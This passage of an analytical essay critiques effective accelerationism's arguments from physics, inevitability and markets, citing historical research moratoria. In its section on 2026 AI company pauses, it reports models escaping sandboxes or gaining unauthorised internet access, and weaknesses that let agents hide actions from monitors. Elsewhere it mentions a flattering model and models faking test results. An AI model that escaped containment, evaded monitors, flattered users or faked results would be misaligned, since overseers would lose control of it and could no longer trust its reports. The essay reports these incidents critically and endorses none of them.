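### Trees, planets and black holes

The LessWrong essay tests dissipative adaptation on much larger systems. A tree eventually gives off nearly all the energy it absorbs from sunlight as heat, but dark soil would turn the same light into heat anyway, so the tree makes little difference to the total. The same is true of life on Earth as a whole. Mercury is lifeless and much smaller than Earth, but it is so much closer to the Sun that it receives roughly as much sunlight, which it also turns into heat.

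One commenter replied that the essay may have picked systems in which life has no advantage, and that life might have one in other systems. That could well be right, and it might help explain how life began. But to find out which systems those are, scientists would have to study their chemistry in detail, as they would have done without the theory.

The argument for e/acc is weaker when applied to the universe as a whole. England's theory describes matter that receives energy from an outside source, and the universe has no known outside source. Black holes also contain far more entropy than all the stars, so the amount life produces is trivial by cosmic standards. The essay describes an imaginary civilisation that uses the power of a whole galaxy and stops two small black holes from merging to protect an inhabited star system. The essay calculates that this prevents more entropy than the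 civilisation produces in a trillion years. People who wanted to maximise entropy would therefore give up on civilisation and look for ways to feed black holes.

### From "is" to "ought"

Suppose all these objections fail and physics does favour growing civilisations. The rest of the argument would then go like this:

1. Matter tends towards states that capture and dissipate more energy.
2. Larger and more intelligent civilisations capture and dissipate more energy.
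3. So nature favours larger and more intelligent civilisations.
4. People ought to promote what nature favours.
5. So people ought to promote larger and more intelligent civilisations.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume complained about writers who describe how things are and then, without explanation, begin to say how they ought to be. Facts alone don't imply a duty, so an argument for a duty also needs a premise about what matters. The first three steps of this argument state only facts. The fourth supplies the missing premise and makes the argument valid, but nothing in thermodynamics supports that premise.

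Step 4 seems plausible partly because "favours" can mean either "makes more likely" or "prefers". Two dice favour a total of seven in the first sense, because seven comes up more often than any other total, but it doesn't follow that anyone should try to roll a seven. The physics supports at most this first meaning, while the phrase "will of the universe" suggests the second.

Step 4 would also excuse the imaginary doctor in the comment on the *Notes*, who left a woman's cancer untreated. Verdon could reply that medicine is itself a product of the growth that nature favours. But then whatever people do is equally natural, including passing laws against AI, and step 4 gives them no reason to choose one action over another.

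Others have derived the opposite duty from the same physics. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) describes the "thermodynamic imperative" of Wilhelm Ostwald, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1909: "Waste not free energy; treasure it and make the best use of it." In a later version of this ethics, all living beings should minimise the total entropy of the universe. Ostwald would have praised a factory that halved its fuel use without making fewer goods, while someone who wanted to maximise dissipation would have to regret the change.

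In the *Notes*, Verdon and bayeslord don't quite choose between entropy and utility. Near the beginning, they say that the universe favours matter that turns free energy into entropy. Later, when they discuss the "will of the universe", they say that civilisation turns free energy into "utility". A hospital and an otherwise empty warehouse full of electric heaters can use the same power and produce nearly the same entropy, but only the hospital is useful to people, and a physicist can't tell that from a meter reading.

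*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) takes the same step. It asks whether people should halt the growth of computing, given that it could overload the biosphere, and answers with "an unequivocal no" on the grounds that growth and increasing complexity are "innate, physical imperatives of the universe". If "imperatives" means that growth has to happen, the question of whether to halt it doesn't arise. If it means that people are under orders to pursue growth, someone needs to explain who gave the orders and why people should obey them.

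Some philosophers think that Hume separated "is" from "ought" too sharply. John Searle argued in 1964 that if Jones promises to pay Smith five dollars, it follows that Jones ought to pay. Philippa Foot thought that living things have standards of their own, so that an oak with shallow roots is a defective oak, and that something similar holds for people. Even if both were right, it wouldn't help Verdon much. Searle's example depends on a promise, and nobody has promised the universe that they will pursue growth. Foot's standards come from what a particular kind of creature needs to live well, and the universe isn't a creature with needs. Verdon could look for a standard in human needs instead, but then those needs, rather than thermodynamics, would determine what counts as growth worth having.

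### Growth as a means

The best way to repair the argument is to drop step 4 and start from something people already value. Most people want humanity to survive and to live well. If using more energy helps with that, they have a good reason to want more energy, and the argument avoids Hume's objection. Verdon moves toward this version when he says that life has to expand to survive.

More energy clearly helps people live well when they have very little. A village clinic with electricity can keep vaccines cold and deliver babies at night. The connection weakens as energy use rises. Italians use a little over a third as much energy per person as Americans and live about four years longer. Diet, guns and health care account for some of that difference, which confirms that rich countries have better ways to lengthen lives than burning more fuel. The evidence supports much greater energy use in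 poor countries such as Chad, but not ever greater use everywhere.

The argument from survival is harder to test. A single asteroid could destroy a species that lives on only one planet, and Verdon and bayeslord add that most of the free energy lies beyond the solar system. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* warns that changing environments inevitably erase systems that stop adapting. But a system can adapt without growing. Some bacteria survive hard times by turning into spores, which use almost no energy and can revive years later. A civilisation might likewise protect itself better by building a telescope to spot asteroids than by doubling its power supply.

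If conscious beings had to compete with machines that felt nothing, the machines might win. The *Notes* dismiss this worry on the ground that such "zombie" intelligences would be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage, but Verdon gives no evidence for this. England's equations contain no term for consciousness, and for all anyone knows, a machine that felt nothing would use less energy than one that suffered. Verdon needs the claim to be true, because otherwise nature might favour the outcome he most fears.

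The repaired argument is much better than the original, but it makes growth a means to an end. Someone who accepts it should support growth where it helps people survive or live well and oppose it where it doesn't. Telling these cases apart involves practical questions about things like clinics, power stations and asteroids, and economics is more useful than thermodynamics for answering them.

### What the Kardashev scale measures

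Verdon's favourite measure of progress, the Kardashev scale, has the same problem. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev introduced it in 1964, in a paper about detecting radio signals from other civilisations. He sorted civilisations by power because one with more power could send a stronger signal, not to rank their merit. His Type I civilisation used about 4 × 10^12 watts, roughly what humanity used at the time.

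The American astronomer Carl Sagan later raised the threshold for Type I to 10^16 watts and proposed a formula for the levels in between:

K = (log10 P − 6)/10

P is the power that a civilisation uses, in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. The logarithm of that number is 13.3, so K is about 0.73. Each increase of 0.1 in K requires ten times as much power. To reach Type I, humanity would have to use 500 times as much power as it does now, which would take about 314 years at 2 percent growth a year. Verdon sets a higher threshold, all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is about 17 times Sagan's figure and would take about 460 years to reach at the same growth rate.

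After that, physics starts to limit growth. If growth continued at 2 percent a year, Sagan's Type II would follow about 1,160 years after his Type I, and Type III another 1,160 years later. But the Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so even a civilisation that travelled at the speed of light couldn't reach most of its stars in that time.

Heat would become a problem much sooner. If people produced 10^16 watts in nuclear reactors on the ground, the waste heat would be about 20 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps about 4 watts per square metre. Solar panels would add less heat, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the Earth anyway, and people could put some industry in space. An accelerationist can accept all this and still want growth, but it would have to slow down or move off the Earth.

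The larger problem is that the number measures how much power people use, not how well they live. Two planets that each had eight billion people and used 2 × 10^13 watts would both score 0.73, however different life on them was. On one, the power might run homes, hospitals and trains, and most people might live to ninety in good health. On the other, a dictator might keep nearly everyone in labour camps, where they feed furnaces that cast bronze statues of him.

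Now suppose engineers on the first planet invent better motors and insulation, and people there live exactly as before on half the power. Their planet's score falls to 0.70, which puts the dictator's planet ahead. He can extend his lead by leaving the furnaces burning all night, so a ruler with enough fuel could manipulate Verdon's measure quite easily.

A commenter on the LessWrong essay compares energy use to lines of computer code. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that programmers should count these as lines spent, not lines produced, because a shorter program is better if it does the same job. Verdon could answer that energy use, like GDP, is only a rough measure, and that richer and healthier countries do tend to use more energy. That answer is fair for comparing Chad with Italy today but much less convincing for planning the next thousand years, because people who try to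 raise a rough measure for that long will eventually find ways to do so without getting what they wanted.

The essay suggests a "thermodynamic GDP", which would measure how many useful steps energy passes through before it becomes waste heat, and how complex those steps are. This would probably rank a hospital above a warehouse full of heaters. But it might not rank the first planet above the second, because the dictator could run his camps with sophisticated machines.

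## Can technological progress be stopped or slowed?

The accelerationists' second premise, that nobody can stop technocapital, may still be true even though physics gives nobody a duty to pursue growth. The premise can mean that progress will continue whatever anyone does, that no company or country can stop it alone because competitors would carry on, or that people could stop it but would lose too much by doing so.

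Only the inevitability claim rules out stopping. If the rivalry claim is true, competitors could still stop together. The cost claim is a warning against stopping, which would be unnecessary if stopping were impossible.

### Who claims what

Land states the case for inevitability most plainly in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, where he calls mankind capital's "temporary host, not its master". He thinks institutions can no longer decide anything in time, so "events increasingly just happen". He adds that colder accelerationists tend to laugh when people finally announce that they must do something.

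Verdon's comparison of thermodynamics with gravity sounds like a claim that technological progress is inevitable, but his warnings about being left behind and helping the West's adversaries are about rivalry. When he calls deceleration "the real killer", he is talking about the harm it would do. Andreessen claims that progress is inevitable when he describes a never-ending machine, but his charge that delay is a form of murder is about harm, and it assumes that delay is possible.

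In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) found determinism in Andreessen's manifesto and in texts from two research institutes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects advanced AI to wipe out humanity unless governments halt it, and the Distributed AI Research Institute studies present harms such as bias. As Oldenburg and Papyshev read him, Andreessen rejects technological determinism in theory but treats free markets as the only route to prosperity. That is a fair description of the manifesto, but someone can believe that only free markets bring prosperity without believing that societies will choose them. The charge of determinism fits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute even less well, because it predicts disaster only if governments fail to act, which gives them a reason to act.

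Oldenburg and Papyshev also find determinism in Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI, which says the United States must "act decisively to retain global leadership". But this wording implies that the United States could lose its lead, so the order is better evidence of a belief in rivalry between countries than of determinism.

### Land's loop

Land's argument for inevitability starts from positive feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change, as when a microphone picks up its own amplified sound and the speakers howl. A thermostat uses negative feedback, turning the heating down when a room gets too warm so that the temperature stays near one value. Land thinks commerce and industry "mutually excite each other" through positive feedback. For example, a mill owner sells cloth at a profit and buys faster looms. The looms make cloth cheaper, more people buy it, and the profits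 pay for even faster looms. *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017) finds the same loop in Marx's formula M–C–M′, in which an owner turns money into commodities, sells them for more money and begins again.

Such a loop runs away only if it is strong enough. Suppose every £100 that manufacturers spend on machines earns enough to buy another £110 of machines. After twenty rounds, they are spending nearly seven times as much. If every £100 earns only £90, their spending falls to about an eighth of its original level over the same period. A tax, a safety rule or a shortage of copper could lower the return enough to turn growth into decline, without anyone having to shut down the economy.

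Land's own example is the hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off a fusion explosion. Nuclear power stations also run on fission, but their operators keep the chain reaction steady with rods that absorb neutrons.

Land accepts that capitalism can be slowed. He mentions its "retardations, partial compensations, or inhibitions", and has accused the left of building an "ever more perfectly weighted decelerator". But he treats these as interruptions of what capitalism essentially is. He also writes that whatever can keep feeding acceleration "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". This wins his argument with the left accelerationists by definition, since a socialist economy that accelerated would count as capital too, but it doesn't help predict whether acceleration will continue.

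His argument about time is better, because it would hold even if people could control the loop in principle. As technology speeds up, people have less time for each decision, while parliaments take about as long as they always did. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, and ChatGPT appeared halfway through. But people can make some decisions in advance. After the crash of 1987, American stock exchanges adopted rules that halt trading automatically when prices fall far enough, so nobody has to make that decision during the fall.

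### Brakes inside capitalism

Vincent Le, a philosopher who has written several studies of Land, objected in 2018 that capitalists themselves slow technology down, because protecting their existing profits leads them in the long run to cut investment and research. For example, a Kodak engineer built a digital camera in 1975, but the company made its money from film and was slow to sell one.

Land could reply that Kodak's competitors sold digital cameras anyway, and that Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012. That reply works only if competitors don't agree to hold a technology back. From 1925 the world's main makers of light bulbs belonged to the Phoebus cartel, which limited the life of a standard bulb to 1,000 hours. A laboratory tested the members' bulbs, and the cartel fined companies whose bulbs lasted too long. The companies' motives were poor, but they restrained one another across several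 countries until the Second World War.

The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek considers Land "far too optimistic" and accuses him of mistaking one possible outcome of present trends for the goal of history. Someone could easily have made the same mistake about aircraft in 1969, when Concorde first flew, by assuming that speeds would keep rising as they had since 1903 until every airliner was supersonic. But Concorde burned a great deal of fuel, and several countries banned sonic booms over land. Since Concorde retired in 2003, airline passengers have flown at less than half its speed. Computing may not stall in the same way, but its past progress alone can't rule that out.

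The Italian theorist Franco Berardi also distinguishes what could happen from what must happen. *Accelerationism Questioned from the Point of View of the Body* (Berardi, 2013) mainly criticises left-wing writers, especially Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, who expected networked workers to outgrow capitalism. Berardi agrees that capitalism already contains the beginnings of a different society, but argues that they may not develop, because financial power or people's own psychology can block them. The same reasoning applies to Land's singularity.

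However, Berardi gives little reason to think capitalism can be slowed down. He thinks it survives crises because it runs on automatic procedures that move faster than the human brain and hardly need rational government. On this point he is closer to Land than to Land's critics.

### Predictions that come true because people believe them

Land and his colleagues at Warwick used the word "hyperstition" for an idea that helps make itself true. Land describes it as a positive feedback loop that includes culture. People hear a prediction and act on it, and their actions make the prediction more likely to come true.

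Predictions can help make themselves true in ordinary ways, because people act on them. If enough customers believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, a rate he later changed to every two years. Chip makers came to use "Moore's law" as a timetable. Each company invested to keep up with it, partly because it expected its competitors to do the same.

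Governments may be doing something similar with AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study by Bareis and Katzenbach, which found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable. Bareis and Katzenbach warned of a "lock-in" effect, in which governments that have invested because of a promise then need it to come true.

But belief can't make every technology work. Investors put more than $700 million into Theranos, which promised to run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood, but the chemistry didn't work.

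Hyperstition is also hard to reconcile with the claim that technological progress is inevitable. If a future arrives partly because people believe in it, it might not arrive if they don't. Verdon accepts this when he warns against pessimism. Land could reply that the process produces whatever beliefs it depends on, but then he would have to explain why it has also produced so many people who want to regulate it.

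### Why campaign for the inevitable?

If technological acceleration is inevitable, it's odd that it should need a movement. Unconditional accelerationists, a small online group whom Land praised in 2017, avoid this problem by having no programme. They hold that people neither can nor should do anything about acceleration, so *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* denies that their theory is fundamentally political. Verdon and Andreessen can't avoid the problem this way, because they want to influence laws.

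Marxists had the same difficulty with the revolution. In the preface to *Capital*, Marx wrote that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". An accelerationist can likewise say that technology's direction is fixed, but that people can affect its speed and where it arrives first. Even if AGI is certain to come, it matters whether it comes in five years or thirty, and in which country.

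This is a good reason to have a movement, but it also supports much of the opponents' case. Many of them want a delay, not a permanent ban. The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause. If laws can delay a technology by ten years, safety researchers get ten more years to work on it, whatever happens afterwards.

Another answer comes from the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen, who suggested in 1986 that an outcome can be inevitable because of what people will predictably choose to do, rather than regardless of what they do. A fire crew is almost certain to put out a fire in a waste bin, but the firefighters still have to turn up. In the same way, e/acc could be one of the means by which technocapital wins. "Nobody can stop AI" would then mean that too few people will ever want to stop it badly enough to succeed. That is a prediction about human behaviour, and there is plenty of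 historical evidence about how people respond to technologies that frighten them.

### Scientists who held back

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that someone might put genes from a cancer-causing animal virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Scientists seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on these precautions in 1976, and loosened them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

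The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research covered only a few kinds of experiment and lasted about seven months, so nobody had to give up a career. Few laboratories could do the work, many of their leaders knew one another, and the American ones relied heavily on NIH money. Competition put more strain on the rules that followed. In 1977, scientists in San Francisco who were racing a Harvard group to clone the rat insulin gene used a carrier for the gene that the NIH hadn't yet certified. They said they had destroyed the material, and they repeated the experiment with an approved carrier. Neither the moratorium nor the rules stopped the technology, and human insulin made by bacteria went on sale in the early 1980s.

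Restraint has lasted longer with human germline editing, which makes changes to embryos that the resulting children can pass on. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, and that none explicitly permitted it. In November 2018, however, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. Nobody has confirmed the birth of an edited child outside his experiment.

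His breach didn't start a race, mainly because others had little to gain by following him. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Fertility clinics in many countries need licences, and editing embryos gives a country no military advantage. But commercial interest may be growing. In 2025 a start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to research embryo editing.

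Leo Szilard had less success with nuclear physicists. In early 1939 Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, saw that if a splitting uranium atom released enough neutrons to split others, someone might be able to build a bomb. He asked his colleagues to keep their measurements secret from Germany. Enrico Fermi agreed reluctantly. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris thought the news was already public, and published its figure for the number of neutrons on 22 April. Two days later, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German military authorities about a possible new explosive.

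Szilard's plan to keep fission research secret needed every team to cooperate, and one team was enough to ruin it. Physicists were competing for credit, Europe was preparing for war, and Joliot-Curie had no way to check what other laboratories were withholding. American and British physicists did stop publishing on fission in 1940, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the subject had disappeared from their journals. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

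AI is more like fission than embryo editing, because companies and armies expect a large advantage from being ahead. However, training the largest models takes enormous data centres and specialised chips, which are much harder to hide than neutron counts.

### The pauses of 2026

The pauses at AI companies in 2026 bear more directly on rivalry, because leading competitors chose them in the middle of the race. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, Time, 18 August 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed environment for testing. OpenAI's own account, "Path to Astra" (September 2026), describes a narrower pause. For two weeks, OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning on the latest models it was preparing for release. In this stage of training, a model practises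 tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, and six days later it began to release GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model.

Anthropic paused less. In a 31 August post, "Improving our alignment and security efforts", it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It released a new version of its Claude Fable model the next day.

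OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This pause was much broader, covering the training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it restarted reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI now bars internet access during training. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

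OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. The day before, according to The Straits Times, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

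Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators at OpenAI too, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

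### Would competitors stop too?

OpenAI's pauses refute the simplest version of the rivalry claim, that competition prevents any leading company from stopping at all. They are weak evidence about whether a company could stop for longer. Eleven days is 3 percent of a year, and OpenAI spent them on repairs it needed anyway. It also had selfish reasons to pause, because a company whose agents break into other people's systems may end up in court.

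OpenAI's competitors kept going during its September pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before it ended. Both companies must have done most of the work earlier, so the timing doesn't show that either sped up to exploit the pause.

Anthropic's policy supports the rivalry claim more strongly than the pauses weaken it. In February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that, under the new policy, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei's proposals follow the same logic. Anthropic admitted evaluators on its own, which it could do without falling far behind, but it wanted others to join it before it slowed down.

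Whether companies could slow down together depends on what each of them wants most. If each of two companies would most like to race while the other slows, both will race, even if both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If instead each would most like both to slow, and races only because it is afraid of slowing alone, they are in an assurance game, and each will slow down once it trusts the other to do the same. Altman and Musk answered Amodei as people in an assurance game would, but someone in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same thing to get a competitor to slow down.

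Inspection helps in either case, because it limits how much a cheat can gain. If inspectors visited every large data centre once a month, a company that secretly resumed training would get about a month's head start before being caught, and a large enough fine could outweigh that gain. The light bulb makers had a system like this, but Szilard and Joliot-Curie did not, and AI companies don't yet have one for pauses. A competitor that had promised to pause for as long as OpenAI did, and had relied on OpenAI's announcement, would have waited three weeks too long.

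## Do markets and competition steer AI well?

Effective accelerationists would let customers, investors and competitors decide what AI companies build and how carefully they test it. Their third premise is that markets and competition steer technology better than governments do. This premise has a stronger intellectual tradition behind it than their appeal to physics, because it rests on one of the best-known arguments in economics.

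### The price of tin

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that a planner's main difficulty is obtaining the necessary facts, not calculating with them. These facts are scattered among millions of people, and many never appear in statistics. A shipper knows that a steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which flat will be free on Friday. Such facts would be out of date by the time a ministry had collected them.

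Prices let people act on this knowledge without having it. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin. The price of tin rises, so canners use less tin and other manufacturers switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn. Hardly any of them know why tin became expensive, and they don't need to. Hayek compared a manufacturer watching prices to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

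The argument applies well to most uses of AI. A vet who dictates notes between appointments knows things about her work that no official does, and she can try a program for a month and cancel it. If a ministry had needed to approve each use in advance, people would never have tried most of them.

But Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts may be the best judges of scientific knowledge, although somebody still has to choose them. Whether an AI model could help someone grow a dangerous virus is a scientific question. The vet has no special knowledge of it, and the price of her subscription doesn't reflect the answer. Hayek's argument therefore supports letting buyers decide what AI is for much more strongly than it supports letting them decide whether it is safe.

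Hayek didn't oppose all rules either. Block complains in *Hayek's Road to Serfdom* that Hayek was "lukewarm, at best" about laissez-faire. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted limits on working hours and bans on poisonous substances. He also wrote that the price system fails when a factory's smoke harms people who never agreed to it.

### If one body controlled AI

Even a planner who had all the facts could be wicked or wrong. In 1948 Stalin's government made Trofim Lysenko's mistaken theory of heredity official and suppressed ordinary genetics. Soviet biologists who disagreed had no other employer to turn to, and the field took decades to recover. Verdon fears that something similar could happen if a few companies and a government control AI together.

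In a recording played on the Capitalisn't episode *Can AI Even Be Regulated?*, Andreessen says Biden administration officials told him not to fund AI start-ups, because the government would control two or three big companies and protect them from competition. He admits that he is paraphrasing, and he makes his living by funding start-ups. His account also seems at odds with the public record, since the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised in July 2024 against restricting open models for the time being. If the plan existed, Hayek would have disliked it too, since he thought that few people who saw industries run by organised monopolies liked the result.

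But requiring a safety test is very different from planning an industry. A food inspector can close a kitchen that has rats without choosing the menu. Verdon has a better point that large companies may write the rules to suit themselves. If a test costs £5 million, OpenAI can afford it and a start-up may not. Legislators can reduce that problem by exempting small models, as Biden's order did.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* extends the case for competition to governments. It envisions "network states", communities that form online and write their own laws, competing for members and capital. This could work for laws that affect only the people who live under them, but lax laws can also harm outsiders. Shipowners, for example, can already choose which country's rules they follow by registering their ships in places such as Panama and Liberia, and some choose a country because its inspections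 are lax. If an oil tanker registered there breaks up, the spill may pollute another country's coast.

### Costs that fall on strangers

Suppose a company has built an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and expects to make £10 million by releasing it today. There is a 2 percent chance that the agent will disable hospital computers and cost other people £2 billion, which is an expected cost of £40 million. Three months of testing would cost the company £4 million and reduce the chance to 0.2 percent.

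| | Company's profit | Average cost to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | £10 million | £40 million | −£30 million |
| Test first | £6 million | £4 million | +£2 million |

The company benefits from releasing the agent now, even though people as a whole are worse off. This can happen even if its customers aren't foolish, because the agent does what they bought it for and the hospitals had no part in the sale.

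Verdon would make the company liable. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would lose £30 million on average by releasing now, so it would test first. But if the company is worth only £100 million, it can't pay £2 billion, and a 2 percent chance of bankruptcy costs its owners only £2 million on average. They would keep an average of £8 million by releasing now and £5.8 million by testing first, so they would release now.

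Compulsory insurance could solve this. An insurer that had to cover the full £2 billion would charge at least £40 million for the untested agent but could charge about £4 million for the tested one. The owners wouldn't buy that much cover voluntarily, so Verdon's remedy needs more law than he allows for.

We can't tell from the company's £10 million profit whether the release is a good idea. An accelerationist could argue that strangers may benefit too, citing Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create. At that rate, everyone else would gain about £490 million, and even the untested release would do far more good than harm. But Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century of American business, which included harmful products such as leaded petrol as well as beneficial ones such as antibiotics. The company would make the same £10 million whether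 its agent was harmful or beneficial overall.

### What customers reward

Verdon also argues that customers will choose well-behaved AI. David Dalrymple, a safety researcher known as Davidad, now believes something similar. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, he has lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from around 70 percent to below 5 percent. He thinks training a model on written principles tends to make it good, while very heavy training on tasks a computer can grade tends to make it bad. A model trained the second way might, for instance, learn to fake a test result. Customers who catch it will complain or leave, which gives developers a reason to prefer the first method.

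Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, disagrees. He has some hope for training on written principles, but Anthropic's Claude models were trained this way and still misbehaved. He also doubts that every developer will adopt the better method just because it exists. And he thinks Davidad's estimate of the risk is too low. Even if there were a 95 percent chance that AI systems would do what people intended, the risk of disaster would be at least 5 percent, because people could also use obedient systems to cause one.

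Customers can also reward bad behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered people too much. The company explained that it had given extra weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, which had weakened its safeguards against flattery. Public ridicule led OpenAI to withdraw the update within days, which supports Verdon's view. But when OpenAI retired GPT-4o that August, so many people missed its warmth that the company brought it back for paying customers. Verdon's comparison with dog breeding has the same weakness, since breeders also produced the pug, which buyers love even though it often struggles to breathe.

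Professional buyers don't always do better. In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a more efficient Airbus, so it updated its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. It promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a strong reason to play down new flight-control software. That software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Competition and an expert customer had both pushed Boeing towards less training. The government did badly too, because the Federal Aviation Administration had left much of the certification to Boeing's own employees.

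### Machines that check machines

Besides relying on customers, Verdon wants many AI systems of similar strength to keep one another in check, so that nobody has to trust any single company or machine. He called this an "adversarial equilibrium" on the Lex Fridman Podcast. A bank's system can spot fraud attempted by a criminal's system, as spam filters already catch machine-written spam. If open-source models stay close behind the best private ones, no company can get far enough ahead to dominate the rest.

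This works only where a defender can keep up with an attacker. A hundred laboratories that can each make a new virus are more dangerous than one, because one laboratory's virus doesn't stop another's. It also requires competitors of roughly equal strength, and Verdon admitted that the supply of hardware makes this difficult. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC depends on. Anyone who controls one of these companies has power over the whole industry. Verdon hopes that new kinds of chip, including his own company's, will reduce that power.

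So far the industry has moved towards both wider competition and greater concentration. Open models have stayed fairly close to the best private ones. In September 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that an open model from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi scored 46 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, by Xiaomi's own account. The leading private model scored 58. But Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, much of it on data centres. In September Nvidia also confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, though The Next Web reported that Nvidia had promised to keep the site open.

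Access to the same model doesn't give people equal power. A student can download an open model and run one copy on a graphics card, but a company with a large data centre can run hundreds of thousands. If the two disagreed about anything important, the student could do little with one copy to limit what the company did.

### Customers without wages

Markets respond to people partly because people have money to spend, and most people get it by working. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what happens if AI takes over the work. In their scenario, companies replace staff with AI because it is cheaper, and a company that refuses loses customers to those that don't. No machine has to rebel, and each decision makes sense to the manager who makes it, but together these decisions take away the wages that give markets a reason to serve most people.

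Suppose the workers in a town earn £80 million a year and its shareholders earn £20 million. Local builders mainly build ordinary houses. Then AI doubles the town's income to £200 million, of which workers receive £10 million and shareholders £190 million. The builders start building yachts. Prices still match supply to demand, but nearly all the demand now comes from the shareholders. Later, if AI-run companies bought mainly chips and electricity from one another, even the shareholders might have less influence on what gets produced.

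Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence compared with machines but may still grow richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure what they need to live. They extend the argument to governments, which need citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. A government that could tax machines and staff its army with them would have less reason to listen to voters. Some oil-rich states already depend little on taxing their citizens and give them little say in government. Norway shows that this needn't happen, but it was a democracy long before it found oil.

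On Fridman's podcast, Verdon said he expected many workers to be AI and that humans "may dilute ourselves". He thinks people will prosper anyway by augmenting themselves with machines, but he would need to explain how someone without wages or shares could afford the augmentation. When Fridman raised the researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AI over people, Verdon replied that people do the selecting, because only systems that are useful to them keep running. That is true only as long as people are the ones paying for those systems.

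*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. The criticism is reasonable, because people who lose their jobs can still vote, and mass unemployment would give them a strong reason to tax the owners of AI or slow its spread. Wealthy shareholders could also lose interest in elections long before they were able to ignore the results. But this protection would come from politics, so it does little to support the case for leaving AI to the market.

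### Other people's priorities

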